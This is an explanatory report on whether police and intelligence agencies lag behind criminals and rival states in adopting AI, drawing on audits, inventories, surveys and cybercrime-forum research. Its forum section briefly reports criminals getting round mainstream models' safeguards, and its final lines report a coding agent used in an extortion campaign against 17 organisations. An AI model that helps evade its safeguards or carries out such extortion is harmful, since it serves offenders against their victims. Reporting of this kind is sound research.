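# AI adoption by police and intelligence agencies: why it lags behind adversaries and whether that matters

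## What does it mean to say that security agencies lag in adopting AI?

Police forces and intelligence agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to match faces, to search more data than their staff could read and, increasingly, to write text. For several years officials and researchers, most of them American, have said that these agencies adopt AI more slowly than the criminals and rival states they exist to counter. Whether they are right depends largely on what they mean by "agency", "AI", "adoption" and "lag".

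### The agencies and their adversaries

The United States alone has around 18,000 police and law enforcement agencies, many with a couple of dozen officers or fewer. England and Wales have 43 territorial forces. Above the local forces sit national ones such as the FBI and Britain's National Crime Agency. Domestic intelligence services look for spies and terrorists at home: MI5 does this in Britain, and in the United States the FBI does it alongside ordinary criminal investigation. Foreign intelligence services look outward. The CIA and MI6 recruit human sources, while the National Security Agency (NSA) and Britain's GCHQ intercept communications. The armed forces matter here only where they share tools and buying rules with the spies. In the United States that is often, since the NSA and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite pictures, both belong to the Defense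 Department. (The Trump administration has called it the Department of War since September 2025.)

The agencies' adversaries are just as mixed. The *Final Report* of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel set up by Congress, named China and Russia in March 2021 and predicted that cheap commercial AI would also reach "rogue states, terrorists, and criminals." A foreign intelligence service can list its main rivals and study them for decades. A county police force faces thousands of unconnected offenders, most of whom have never used AI to commit a crime, as well as fraud gangs on other continents. It therefore has no single adoption rate for "the adversary" to compare with its own.

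### The kinds of AI

Face-matching software converts a face into a string of numbers and looks for stored faces with similar numbers. A detective might run a still from a shop's camera against the force's custody photographs and get a ranked list of possible matches.

Pattern-finding tools pick out items of interest in large amounts of data, such as payments, phone records or images. In *The Moment of Reckoning* (2021), Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford University, describes an algorithm that counted trucks crossing from China into North Korea on hundreds of satellite images. The algorithm was as accurate as an experienced analyst and 225 times faster.

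Agencies use language models, which produce text after training on enormous amounts of it, to summarise and draft. The CIA has put such models into a platform named OSIRIS. It condenses open-source material (anything public, from newspapers to social media) and lets analysts ask questions about it through a chatbot, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It*.

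Agents, which are newer, are language models that can use other software to carry out a task step by step, such as by running searches, opening files and filling in a form. In January, the Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy that includes two agent projects, one for office work and one for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes.

Agencies also combine these tools. Maven, a targeting system that the US military has been developing since 2017, began with software that recognises objects in images. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) cites one official as saying that image recognition took the military from fewer than 100 targets a day to 1,000, and that adding the language model Claude took it to 5,000. These figures measure speed and don't show whether the targets were the right ones.

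Complaints about slow AI adoption refer to different technologies depending on when they were made. In early 2021, hardly anyone used a language model for office work, and people who warned that agencies were slow to adopt AI mostly meant image recognition and data analysis. Someone who makes the same complaint in 2026 probably means chatbots and AI agents.

### Invention, purchase, pilot, adoption

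Adoption means regular use of a tool in an organisation's real work, as distinct from inventing, buying or piloting it. Suppose a police force buys 5,000 licences for an existing transcription tool, tries it in one station for three months, and finds a year later that 300 officers use it every week. The force has adopted the tool in the work of 300 people out of a possible 5,000. A press release could describe any of these stages, from invention to weekly use, as "police use AI".

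US government statistics have some of the same problems. Under the Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), civilian agencies list each "use case", or specific application of AI, and mark it as pre-deployment (still in development or purchase), pilot, deployed or retired. The 2025 total of about 3,600 includes all of those stages, as FedScoop noted. The "deployed" category covers AI that an agency has authorised as well as AI that it uses, so an approved tool that nobody uses could still count. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to file an inventory.

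Diffusion is the wider process by which a technology spreads through an organisation or a country after its invention. In an interview with The Wire China, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding divided technological change into invention (the first breakthrough), innovation (the first practical application) and diffusion, and argued that political leaders fixate on breakthroughs and neglect diffusion. In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China’s Diffusion Deficit* (2024), Ding finds that China, his main case, is far weaker at spreading technology than at inventing it, much as the Soviet Union was in the 1960s. If he is right, a rival's patents and scientific papers are poor evidence of what its spies and police use. Likewise, the United States has the world's leading AI companies, but its intelligence officers could still rarely use their products.

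An adoption gap is the difference in how much an agency and its adversary use the same kind of AI. AI that either side has invented or bought but not used does not count.

### Behind whom?

An agency can lag behind its adversaries, private firms, or the best AI that exists. People often treat these as the same problem, though an agency can easily lag behind one and not another.

Whether an agency lags in adopting AI depends on the technology and on whom the agency is compared with. In a hypothetical case, a bank checks every card payment with a pattern-finding model as the payment happens, while a police fraud squad runs a similar model over its case files once a week, on software two versions old. The gang the squad is chasing keeps its victims' details in a spreadsheet. The squad is years behind the bank and well behind the best software on the market, but ahead of the gang. If the gang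 then starts writing scam emails with a chatbot that the squad's lawyers have not yet cleared for officers, the squad falls behind the gang on language models but still leads on pattern-finding. An overall verdict requires deciding which of the two matters more, and the squad's best response to many more machine-written emails may well be better pattern-finding and no chatbot at all.

Writers on the subject switch between comparisons, sometimes within a paragraph. *Maintaining the Intelligence Edge* (2021), by a task force at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes American intelligence as "the global gold standard" and, two sentences later, as "flatly behind the technology curve". Both can be true, because the first phrase compares US agencies with other countries' services and the second compares them with the state of the technology. The task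 force also worried that commercial firms with public data and faster adoption would get good analysis to policymakers before the agencies did.

The phrase "adoption gap" has had more than one meaning. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025) uses it for the gap between the US government and the private sector. It reports that private job advertisements were four times as likely as public ones to involve AI, and that public-sector professionals reported using AI less than most Americans did. None of this evidence concerns criminals or foreign intelligence services. The foreword to *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of national security practitioners, also compares government with industry, describing the AI debate as "breathless in industry, ponderous in government". This was the worry that prompted the survey, not one of its results.

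A security organisation can be ahead of its adversaries in using AI and still be behind the best AI available, and leaders of the US military say that theirs is both. In the January strategy, Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote of the military's "lead over our adversaries" in putting AI to use. He also wrote that the Department of War "cannot be working off models that are months or years old", and ordered that new models reach the forces within 30 days of their public release. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes his technology chief, Emil Michael, making a similar comparison: the department "has historically not deployed AI to its full potential". The leaders' claim of a lead is no better as evidence than other people's claims of a lag.

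Vaintrob points out that if AI improves at a faster than linear pace, an organisation that stays a fixed time behind the frontier will fall further behind in what its tools can do. Suppose capability doubles every year and an agency is always two years late. Its tools will always have a quarter of the frontier's capability, but the absolute gap will double every year. The same is true of a drug cartel or a foreign ministry that runs two years late, so a fast-moving frontier does not by itself put an agency behind its adversary.

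### Where the claim came from

Zegart had been writing about spies and algorithms in *Foreign Affairs* since 2019. In January 2021 the CSIS task force on which she served warned that failure to adapt would end in "loss to adversaries and irrelevance to U.S. policy". In her Stanford brief of 1 March 2021, she wrote that American intelligence agencies faced "a moment of reckoning" and risked failure if they could not adopt AI. She called the work under way at the CIA, the NSA and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency promising but "nowhere near enough".

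The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence found that the US government was not prepared to "rapidly adopt AI applications for national security purposes", as TWZ reported in *U.S. ‘Not Prepared To Defend Or Compete’ With China On AI* (2021). The commissioners thought intelligence would gain more from AI than any other national security mission, and they also considered AI tools critical for law enforcement.

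Much of this was prediction. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence wrote in 2021 that the armed forces' technical advantage "could be lost within the next decade", which implies that they still had one. Zegart's five-page brief has no figures on what Chinese or Russian services were using at the time. People now tend to claim that the agencies are already behind, which needs different evidence from a warning that they may lose their lead.

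In April 2024, the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank backed by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, repeated the warning. It told US intelligence agencies that without AI they risked "surprise, intelligence failure", as quoted in Axios's *"Top secret" is no longer the key to good intel* (2024). Schmidt had chaired the 2021 commission. *Intelligence Innovation*, the think tank's report by Usher, Kurata and colleagues (2024), lists Schmidt and the commission's vice-chair, Robert Work, among the think tank's leaders and Zegart among its senior advisers. Another commissioner, Jason Matheny, had served with Zegart on the CSIS task force.

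The four reports come from overlapping groups of people, so they should not count as four separate findings. Some of those involved also had something to sell. The commission's members included the heads of Oracle and of Amazon's cloud business, and the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton was among the CSIS task force's sponsors. This does not make the reports wrong, and many of the people behind them had run the agencies and knew the problems at first hand.

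### The reason usually given

Adversaries are usually said to adopt AI faster because they have fewer rules to follow. Zegart wrote of adversaries "unencumbered by America's constitutional and ethical obligations to protect civil liberties and privacy". The argument also applies to criminals, since a fraud gang doesn't need a warrant, run a tender or have to explain an algorithm to a judge. On rival states, CSIS added that China can steer the work of its civilian technology companies towards military and intelligence uses.

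Few people would dispute that adversaries face fewer limits. It is a further step to say that this makes them adopt faster, because a service with no privacy law still has to train its staff, tidy its data and persuade its managers, and Ding's work on China suggests that a state can be bad at this. (Michael Horowitz's theory of adoption capacity, which Steckler summarises, makes the speed of adoption depend on an institution's ability to reorganise as well as on its money.)

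Whether legal limits hold the agencies back is a separate question. The CSIS task force concluded after dozens of interviews that the main obstacle was culture. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed 111 practitioners, 87 percent of them current or former US government staff. The respondents blamed poor AI skills, badly organised data and slow procurement for holding up military use, though they did name legal frameworks among the weak points in defending against AI threats. The 2021 commissioners thought some safeguards helped adoption. They wrote that if AI systems fail unpredictably, leaders will not adopt them, operators will not use them and Congress will not fund them.

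Whether agencies use each kind of AI less than their adversaries do is a factual question, separate from whether closing any gap would be worth the money, the mistakes and the possible loss of safeguards. On the second question, Hegseth argues that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how reliably an AI system does what its users intend. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, also wants faster adoption, but would keep testing and oversight in place and modernise them. Vaintrob warns that moving too fast can put unsafe systems into government or give outsiders some control over it, while an agency that waits too long may end up adopting AI in a rush after a crisis, with less time to test what it buys.

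## How much AI do police and intelligence agencies use now?

In December 2022 Congress gave the inspectors general of the US intelligence agencies, the independent auditors inside each one, two years to examine their agencies' progress with AI. Three of the public audits cover four of the intelligence community's 18 members: the FBI and the intelligence offices of the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), the Treasury and the Energy Department. They provide a baseline for 2024, but much has changed since.

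### The audits Congress ordered

The law required the auditors to assess what an agency had done to build, buy and use AI for collecting and analysing intelligence, check how many of the law's provisions it had carried out, and list whatever was slowing adoption. They worked mainly from interviews and documents, which can establish that an office has a tool but not how many analysts use it in a given week.

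The compliance scores are weak evidence of how much AI an agency uses, because an agency could score badly when another office was late with its guidance. Ten of the 15 provisions that applied to the FBI, and 11 of the 13 that applied to the Energy Department, could not go ahead until the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the agencies, had acted.

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the DEA's and FBI's Efforts to Integrate Artificial Intelligence* (2024) described the FBI as being in the "early stages" of adopting AI. The bureau had a chief AI officer, an ethics council dating from 2021 and an AI policy dating from October 2024, but it did not yet have a full list of the AI it was using. It had started compiling one in March 2024, beginning with systems that analyse images, and expected to finish that December. FBI staff also told the auditors that suppliers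 sometimes build AI into ordinary software without disclosing it, so the bureau could be using AI without knowing it.

"Early stages" describes only the FBI's national security work. Bureau officials read the law as applying to national security systems and not to ordinary criminal investigation, and the auditors examined only the national security systems. The bureau was further along in its other work, where it had issued a policy on buying and evaluating face recognition in August 2022, more than two years before the audit came out.

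The DEA's intelligence office had one AI tool, built by another intelligence agency, which sorted and summarised foreign news reports about drugs. The office did the rest of its work by hand, reading thousands of investigative reports a month and producing about 800 intelligence products. The auditors thought AI could probably help, but noted that the office had no backlog. The office is the smallest member of the intelligence community and had no plans to buy or build AI tools itself.

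The Treasury's intelligence office had no AI, according to the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *OIA Does Not Have Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025). The law defines AI as roughly any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals set by people, so the finding rules out older pattern-finding software as well as chatbots. The audit appeared in April 2025 but covered June 2023 to April 2024, so it doesn't show what the office uses today.

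The Energy Department's intelligence office was using other agencies' AI and planning some of its own. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Progress Is Needed to Support the Department of Energy’s Integration* (2024) left out AI that the department's national laboratories develop for other intelligence agencies and that those agencies pay for. That AI may well be the more advanced part of the department's work.

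Less is public about the big technical agencies. The DOD Office of Inspector General's *Joint Evaluation of the National Security Agency's Integration of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which predates the law, is classified. The Defense Intelligence Agency's auditors announced a review of AI there in September 2023 (DIA Office of the Inspector General, *Announcement of the Audit of DIA’s Efforts*, 2023). Three of the four offices that the public can read about are small parts of departments with other jobs to do. They probably use less AI than the NSA does, so they shouldn't be taken as typical of American intelligence.

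### What the inventories count

The yearly inventories of civilian agencies' AI use show the trend better than the audits do, though they also have problems. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that 41 agencies reported about 3,600 use cases for 2025, 69 percent more than in 2024 and five times as many as in 2023. Of the use cases with a stated stage of development, nearly 60 percent were pilots or at an earlier stage, so they do not count as adoption.

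The Justice Department, which includes the FBI, the DEA and the Marshals Service, listed 315 entries for 2025, of which 188 were active, MeriTalk reported. If "active" means deployed, about three-fifths of the department's AI is in use, compared with about two-fifths across the government. Law enforcement accounts for about 62 percent of the deployed uses, while most of the pilots and unfinished projects are for administration and IT. A cautious agency might be expected to do roughly the opposite and try AI on paperwork before using it in investigations.

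Some of the growth comes only from better counting. The Department of Justice's *AI Inventory* lists 241 entries for 2024 and reports a 1,507 percent increase on 2023, which implies 15 entries that year. The department's use of AI is very unlikely to have grown 16-fold in a year. For the 2024 count, it had clearer instructions and got answers from all 42 of its components. The later rise from 241 to 315 is probably closer to the real rate of change.

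The FBI's entries in the AI inventory rose from 19 in 2024 to 50 in 2025, 27 of them for law enforcement. But all three uses that the bureau clearly labelled as face recognition have 2025 deployment dates, according to FedScoop's *FBI expands AI-powered biometric, facial recognition capabilities, inventory shows*, although the FBI had reportedly used the technology for years. Taken at face value, those dates make what was mostly a change in the records look like a sudden burst of adoption.

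The total had risen again by August 2026, when Katie Noyes, the FBI's chief AI officer, told a conference that the bureau had 139 approved use cases, according to FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026). An FBI spokesperson said the additional approvals would appear in the next inventory. The bureau has progressed since 2024, when it was still working out what AI it had. It is less clear how far, because approval comes before use and Noyes did not say whether her figure includes secret work that the public list leaves out.

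The audit looked only at the FBI's national security work, while the public inventory mostly covers the rest of the bureau. The "early stages" the audit described in 2024 therefore can't be compared directly with the 50 use cases the inventory listed in 2025. The figures that would show how AI use in FBI counterintelligence has changed are not public.

Counts of use cases also don't show how many people use each tool. One entry might be a transcription tool used by three people, and another a face search open to thousands of agents. A force that replaced ten little-used programs with one that everybody relied on would report a drop from ten use cases to one, even though more of its staff were using AI. The Justice Department merges entries when several components use the same commercial product for the same purpose, so wider use of a tool does not lengthen the list. It also withholds some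 information that it considers sensitive for law enforcement.

### Police forces

The latest figures for American police come from two meetings. At one, a conference on police accreditation, 38 percent of the 217 people polled said they were using AI, 32 percent were testing or evaluating it and 20 percent were not using it, according to the National Policing Institute's *AI in Policing Beyond the Early Adopters* (2026). The institute, a research organisation, believes these results reflect the reality for most agencies. They may overstate adoption, because departments that send people to an accreditation conference are probably better organised than those that don't. Several of the 217 could also have come from the same department.

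The second meeting produced a much higher number. In April 2026 the National Policing Institute invited leaders from 13 agencies, mostly on the West Coast, to a discussion in San Francisco that Microsoft hosted and helped pay for. Its paper *The AI Adoption Strategy Gap in Policing* (2026) states that 83 percent of the agencies had formally deployed at least one AI tool and that 44 percent had given no staff any training in AI. Neither percentage matches a whole number of agencies out of 13, but both fit 18 respondents (15 and 8 of them), so they probably describe people in the room, with some agencies counted twice.

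On this basis the institute wrote that law enforcement "is not behind that curve", meaning the rest of the public sector. A survey by Google Cloud and a research firm had found that 55 percent of public sector leaders were using AI agents. A sample of thirteen invited agencies can't support the institute's claim, and having one AI tool of any kind is a far lower bar than using agents. A safer reading of the two meetings is that many American forces have some AI and many are still trying it out, but nobody knows the proportions.

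Both sets of answers depend on what the respondent counts as AI. Police have had licence plate readers and gunshot detectors for years, and many of these rely on AI. An officer from a department with plate readers on every main road could still answer "not using AI" because it has no chatbot. A survey of formal deployments would also miss unofficial use. One participant in San Francisco said officers were already using AI without anyone's approval. At another agency, a deputy spent two weekends building an app to transcribe interviews, which investigators now use but which wouldn't appear in purchasing records.

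The adoption rate also depends on whether one counts agencies or officers. About 93 percent of America's state and local police agencies have fewer than 100 sworn officers, but most of what people read about police AI comes from the roughly 1,300 larger ones. If all of the larger departments used language models and none of the smaller ones did, adoption would be 7 percent by agency but far higher by officer, because the larger departments employ so many officers. A resident of a big city would think that every police force in the country had the technology.

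Britain has far fewer police forces than the United States, so its police use of AI should be easier to measure. In June 2026 it opened PoliceAI, a national centre for developing, testing and scaling up AI across all 43 forces in England and Wales, with £75 million over three years. That averages about £580,000 per force per year, which is useful for a small force but minor for London's. The National Policing Institute presents the centre as a model for the United States, along with the six AI principles that Britain's police chiefs have agreed every force must follow. The centre and the principles show that British police intend to use more AI, but they don't measure how much police use now.

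### The CIA and the NSA

Public knowledge of AI at the CIA comes mostly from speeches. In April 2026 its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that the agency had more than 300 AI projects the previous year and had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time (Government Executive, *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, 2026). He said that over the coming years AI "coworkers" would draft key judgments, edit for clarity and check drafts against the agency's professional standards. He expected officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

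Ellis's 300 projects are compatible with a single AI-generated report, since most of the projects are probably for sorting, translating or searching material rather than writing finished intelligence, and analysts can use a chatbot such as the one in OSIRIS without the result counting as AI-generated. But the 300 may include experiments, and Ellis didn't say how many officers regularly use any of them. His figure is close to the Justice Department's 315 entries, but that doesn't show that the two use AI to a similar extent.

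In a June speech, CIA director John Ratcliffe spoke of the agency's "widespread adoption of AI" and of nearly 400 acquisitions in six months, but he did not say how many of those were AI (*Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, 2026). Most of his audience sells technology to the government, so he had good reason to describe the CIA as a keen customer. Still, an agency that is buying at this pace and has published a rough number of projects is in a different position from the Treasury office, which had none.

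Recent news about the NSA is mostly about plans. The agency intended to set up five mission centres, one of them for AI, starting in October 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers*). Its former director Paul Nakasone thought the overhaul was probably necessary but warned that success would depend on how well the agency carried it out (Otto, 2026, *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’*). The NSA's cybersecurity chief has said that jobs that take analysts days or weeks will go "much faster" with AI (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*). These plans don't show whether the agency is only starting to use AI or has used machine learning on intercepted messages for years and now wants to add language models.

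Cyber Command, the military's hacking and network defence force, requested $5 million for its main AI effort in fiscal 2026 and $138 million for fiscal 2027, according to *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* (Matishak, 2026). The 27-fold increase suggests that the command was not spending much on this effort before. The $138 million is only a request, and operators will not be using what it pays for until some time after the money arrives.

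### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon's chatbot platform, GenAI.mil, has the most users of any programme here. It opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. The department's technology chief said it had 80,000 AI users that month and 1.5 million people on the platform by June, DefenseScoop (2026) reported. By the start of September, the platform had 1.7 million users out of a workforce of about 3 million, and the department was adding ChatGPT and Grok, according to Fortune (2026).

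It isn't clear who counts as a user of the Pentagon's AI platform. The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* called the 1.5 million "daily users" and put the workforce at 3.5 million. If that is right, more than two in five of the department's people were using a chatbot every day within half a year. If the figure instead covers everyone who has ever signed in, it could include hundreds of thousands who tried the platform once because their commander told them to. DefenseScoop reported that staff had also used the platform to create 100,000 agents by April, but that figure doesn't show how many were used more than once.

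Even on the less flattering reading, access to a good language model has gone from rare in the department in 2024 to ordinary now. The known uses are mostly office work, such as writing job descriptions and reports to Congress. The total does not show how many analysts at the department's intelligence agencies use GenAI.mil, or whether they use it for intelligence work.

### Maven in the Iran war

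Maven is the clearest example of a security organisation using AI in its core work. At the US command for the Middle East, its software drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Image-recognition models mark possible targets in satellite pictures and drone video with a yellow box. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an operator can select a box, compare the aircraft or weapons within reach by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result, all on the same screen. Staff used to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems.

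The reported rise to 1,000 and then 5,000 targets a day comes from one unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, whom the journalist Katrina Manson interviewed for a book. A CSIS report that US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war gives some support to the lower figure.

The 5,000 figure is harder to reconcile with the number of strikes that followed. Steckler reports that the military struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. If Maven really handled 5,000 targets a day throughout, the military attacked roughly one in fifteen of them. Either operators seldom needed that capacity, or most of what they put through the system never led to a strike. In both cases, the supply of targets no longer limited the campaign, so a faster Maven would not have increased the number of strikes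 much.

The figure may also be out of date. The language model behind it was Anthropic's Claude. After Anthropic refused to drop its limits on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. When CSIS described the system, it was unclear which model would replace Claude. An agency can lose a capability it has already adopted, and a yearly count might never show the loss.

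There is no recent published count of Maven's users. It had more than 20,000 in May 2025. CSIS puts the current total at roughly 80,000, but this is a guess that assumes the number has kept doubling every six months, as Palantir, which builds the software, claims. In an exercise run by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Exercises are easier than wars, but even a much smaller reduction in staff would be large.

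### The spread between agencies

AI use varies so much among these organisations that an average would mislead. In 2024, an analyst at the DEA's intelligence office read investigative reports one by one, while a targeting officer in the Middle East worked from a screen that combined 179 sources. The DEA's office and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which then ran Maven's image models, both belong to the intelligence community. The community's measured level of adoption would depend mainly on whether one counted agencies, staff or money.

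Size accounts for part of the spread, though less than it appears from the raw counts. Brookings found that large federal agencies (more than 15,000 employees) reported an average of 211 use cases in 2025, while small ones (fewer than 1,000) reported an average of five. But an agency with 60,000 employees and 211 use cases would have 3.5 per thousand employees, while one with 500 employees and five use cases would have ten. Small agencies that use AI at all may be using as much of it per employee as large ones.

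Small intelligence offices mainly lack the means to build or test AI tools themselves, but they can borrow tools from other agencies. The DEA's office got its only tool that way, the Energy Department's office was using other agencies' AI, and the Treasury's auditors expected its office to rely on larger agencies too. A single agency's decision to share a good tool could therefore raise adoption in several small offices within months. An American police department with 30 officers has no similar network to borrow from. It can buy a commercial tool, wait for its state or a larger neighbouring department to help, or do without. The country's 18,000 departments are each making that choice separately.

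## Are criminals adopting AI faster than the police?

Burton (2025) concluded in *AI and Serious Online Crime*, a report for the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, that British police lack the tools to deal with criminals who use AI. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) summed up their advice to police, policymakers and industry as "don't panic". Burton's evidence comes from people who fight crime, while Hughes and colleagues read what cybercriminals write to one another. The two studies also deal largely with different offenders, so they conflict less than they seem to.

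### The case for a gap

Burton's team spent four months interviewing and consulting people in government, industry and law enforcement in Britain and Europe. They judged that criminal use of AI was at an early stage but accelerating substantially, above all in financial crime, phishing, romance scams and child sexual abuse material. Participants at a workshop the institute helped run that month discussed cases in which fraudsters had used video deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people) to obtain bank transfers, and multilingual chatbots to run several romance scams at once. Some of the cases involved tens of millions of pounds, according to *AI, the Evolution and Responses to Crime*.

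Interviews can show what worries investigators, but they are a poor way to measure a rate of change. The team's main recommendation was an AI Crime Taskforce inside the National Crime Agency. Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime* explains that the taskforce would exist partly to gather data from across UK law enforcement on which criminal groups use AI. Police would have little need for this if they already had a good national count, so the "acceleration" is probably expert opinion more than measurement. Digital Watch's *National Crime Agency responds to AI crime warning* reported that the agency promised to "closely examine" the recommendations.

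Europol, the EU's police agency, has made a similar case. Its director, Catherine De Bolle, spoke in March 2025 of "a digital arms race", Fortune (2025) reported. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) warns of a widening "velocity gap" between cybercriminals and the police. Its detailed account of fraud call centres shows AI adoption in the full sense: language models write scripts for the staff and help with code, while voice bots ring potential victims in bulk and pass the promising ones to a human.

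Europol is less clear about AI agents. It calls them "a developing driver for crime" in its chapter on fraud, but says in its closing chapter that criminals are already starting to use agents that can run a whole crime with little human help. Both could be true if only a few groups are using such agents.

Europol relies mainly on intelligence about investigations it supported in 2025, and it does not estimate the size of the velocity gap. Much of the gap also has little to do with AI, and even the best language model would not get police the records they need in time. Suspects use encrypted messaging, companies delete records before investigators ask for them, and requests to other countries take too long.

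The evidence is stronger for child sexual abuse material. A 28-year-old sold subscriptions to AI-generated material to customers in 29 countries, and about 1,500 members of his or her private community swapped advice on making images and avoiding detection. Police have identified 273 suspects and arrested 25 people. Offenders often train image models on real abuse material and run them on their own computers, where no AI company can see the activity. Every synthetic image also adds to the number that investigators must sort through to find real children.

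### What victims reported to the FBI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) takes reports from the public, mostly Americans. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 22,364 complaints with some connection to AI, out of just over a million. Victims in those cases lost $893 million, out of total losses of $20.9 billion.

| Type of crime | Complaints mentioning AI | Share of complaints of that type | Share of losses of that type |
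|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | 6.0% | 7.3% |
| Job scams | 691 | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Romance and similar scams | 626 | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Ransomware | 16 | 0.4% | 0% |
| All internet crime | 22,364 | 2.2% | 4.3% |

Investment fraud accounts for 71 percent of the AI-related losses. Fraudsters use AI to hold thousands of slightly different conversations and to make videos in which a celebrity or chief executive appears to recommend the scheme. Voice-cloning calls, in which a relative seems to be in trouble, get a lot of press but cost victims only just over $5 million.

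The true figures could be much higher. Someone who receives a fluent email cannot tell whether a chatbot wrote it, and the FBI thinks many victims of investment fraud do not realise how far AI was involved. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a boss or supplier to get a company to send money, and the victim expects a well-written message. Ransomware victims see a locked screen, not the code behind it, so the 16 complaints are almost no evidence of how ransomware gangs write their software.

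The FBI's figures may also overcount some AI-enabled crime, because the label covers any complaint with "AI-related information", which could include a scam that merely advertises a fake AI trading program. The FBI did not use the label in 2023 or 2024, so its figures cannot show whether AI-enabled crime is growing.

The Consumer Federation of America estimates that AI-enabled fraud cost $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes in 2025* (2026). That is about seven times the FBI's figure, and the federation's estimate for all online crime is also about seven times the FBI's. The federation appears to have scaled up both figures to account for unreported crimes, which is reasonable, but its estimate provides no new evidence of how often criminals use AI.

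### What criminals write on their forums

The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre holds more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels, going back more than 15 years. Hughes and colleagues searched them for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding", which means getting a chatbot to write software from instructions in plain language. They kept the 97,895 threads that began between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and December 2025. Software grouped these by topic, and two researchers analysed about 3,200 of them. One of them also went through about 20,000 more discussions to understand the culture. The team had a language model sort the threads too. It picked out relevant ones about four times in five, but the categories it gave them were nearly always wrong, so the team did not use them.

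AI helped most in schemes that criminals had already automated and that earned very little per victim or click. Forum members used AI to write articles for ad-funded spam websites, run social media bots and carry out romance scams. One scammer described answering messages in a cloned voice and making live deepfake video calls to a few doubters. Members often earned little, sometimes a few hundred dollars a week, and still spent a lot of time editing the AI's output. AI also hurt their business. Google's AI summaries took visitors away from spam sites, and romance scammers complained that some potential victims now preferred chatbots.

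AI saved people who could already program time on routine code, but beginners gained little because they could not tell which part of the AI's code had failed or how to ask for a fix. Ready-made hacking scripts were easier for them to use. Few offenders needed AI to make up for a lack of programming skill, because most cybercrime takes little programming.

Forum members mostly used ordinary commercial AI products. They were excited about specialist criminal chatbots such as WormGPT and asked for free access, but the researchers found no significant evidence that these chatbots helped novices to learn or to build working tools. When one much-publicised product closed, people claiming to be its developers wrote that it was just an unrestricted ChatGPT. From late 2024, members struggled to get round the safeguards on mainstream models because tricks that worked usually failed within a week.

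Europol, by contrast, calls the dark web "an important hub for malicious large language models". Its source for that passage is a post by a unit of Palo Alto Networks, which sells computer security. Hughes and colleagues point out that such companies have an incentive to present small experiments as a major trend. Their reading of the forums is better evidence on this point, and Europol agrees with them that criminals often use public models with the safeguards bypassed.

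The researchers later added data up to July 2026, bringing the sample to 175,290 threads. Since January, forum members had taken up Claude for coding in large numbers, at about the same time as the legitimate software industry. They still needed expertise to get anything useful out of it. Many announced a finished program and then complained that they couldn't make money from it. Forum members used AI agents mostly for dull administrative work and running bots.

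By mid-2026 these offenders had adopted AI, though it had not transformed their business. "Don't panic" is a judgement about AI's effects, not about whether cybercriminals use it. They seem to have adopted it about as fast as commercial programmers did, which may well be faster than the police, since many American departments were still only testing AI in 2026.

The study leaves out states and organised crime groups, and it covers forums that anyone can join. Models have also improved since its data ended. A forum member with a very profitable method has good reason to keep it secret. The researchers reply that useful methods are normally offered for sale as tools or tutorials, and that they found hardly any. This is a fair answer for hacking tools, which often earn more when their makers sell them, but a weaker one for a large fraud operation that has its own staff and no need to sell its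 scripts to strangers.

Hughes and colleagues accept this limit. They saw little practical discussion of deepfakes in corporate fraud and suspected that the groups using them were more professional. The forum study therefore gives little reason to doubt Burton's and Europol's findings on organised fraud. It is much stronger evidence that AI has not turned large numbers of amateurs into capable hackers.

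### What agents changed in 2026

AI companies can see what a criminal asked a model to do and what the model did next, which neither the police nor forum researchers can. One case in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) was an extortion campaign by criminals using the company's coding agent. They targeted at least 17 organisations, including emergency services and religious institutions, according to HSToday's *Report Details How Cybercriminals Are Exploiting AI for Extortion, Fraud, and Ransomware*.

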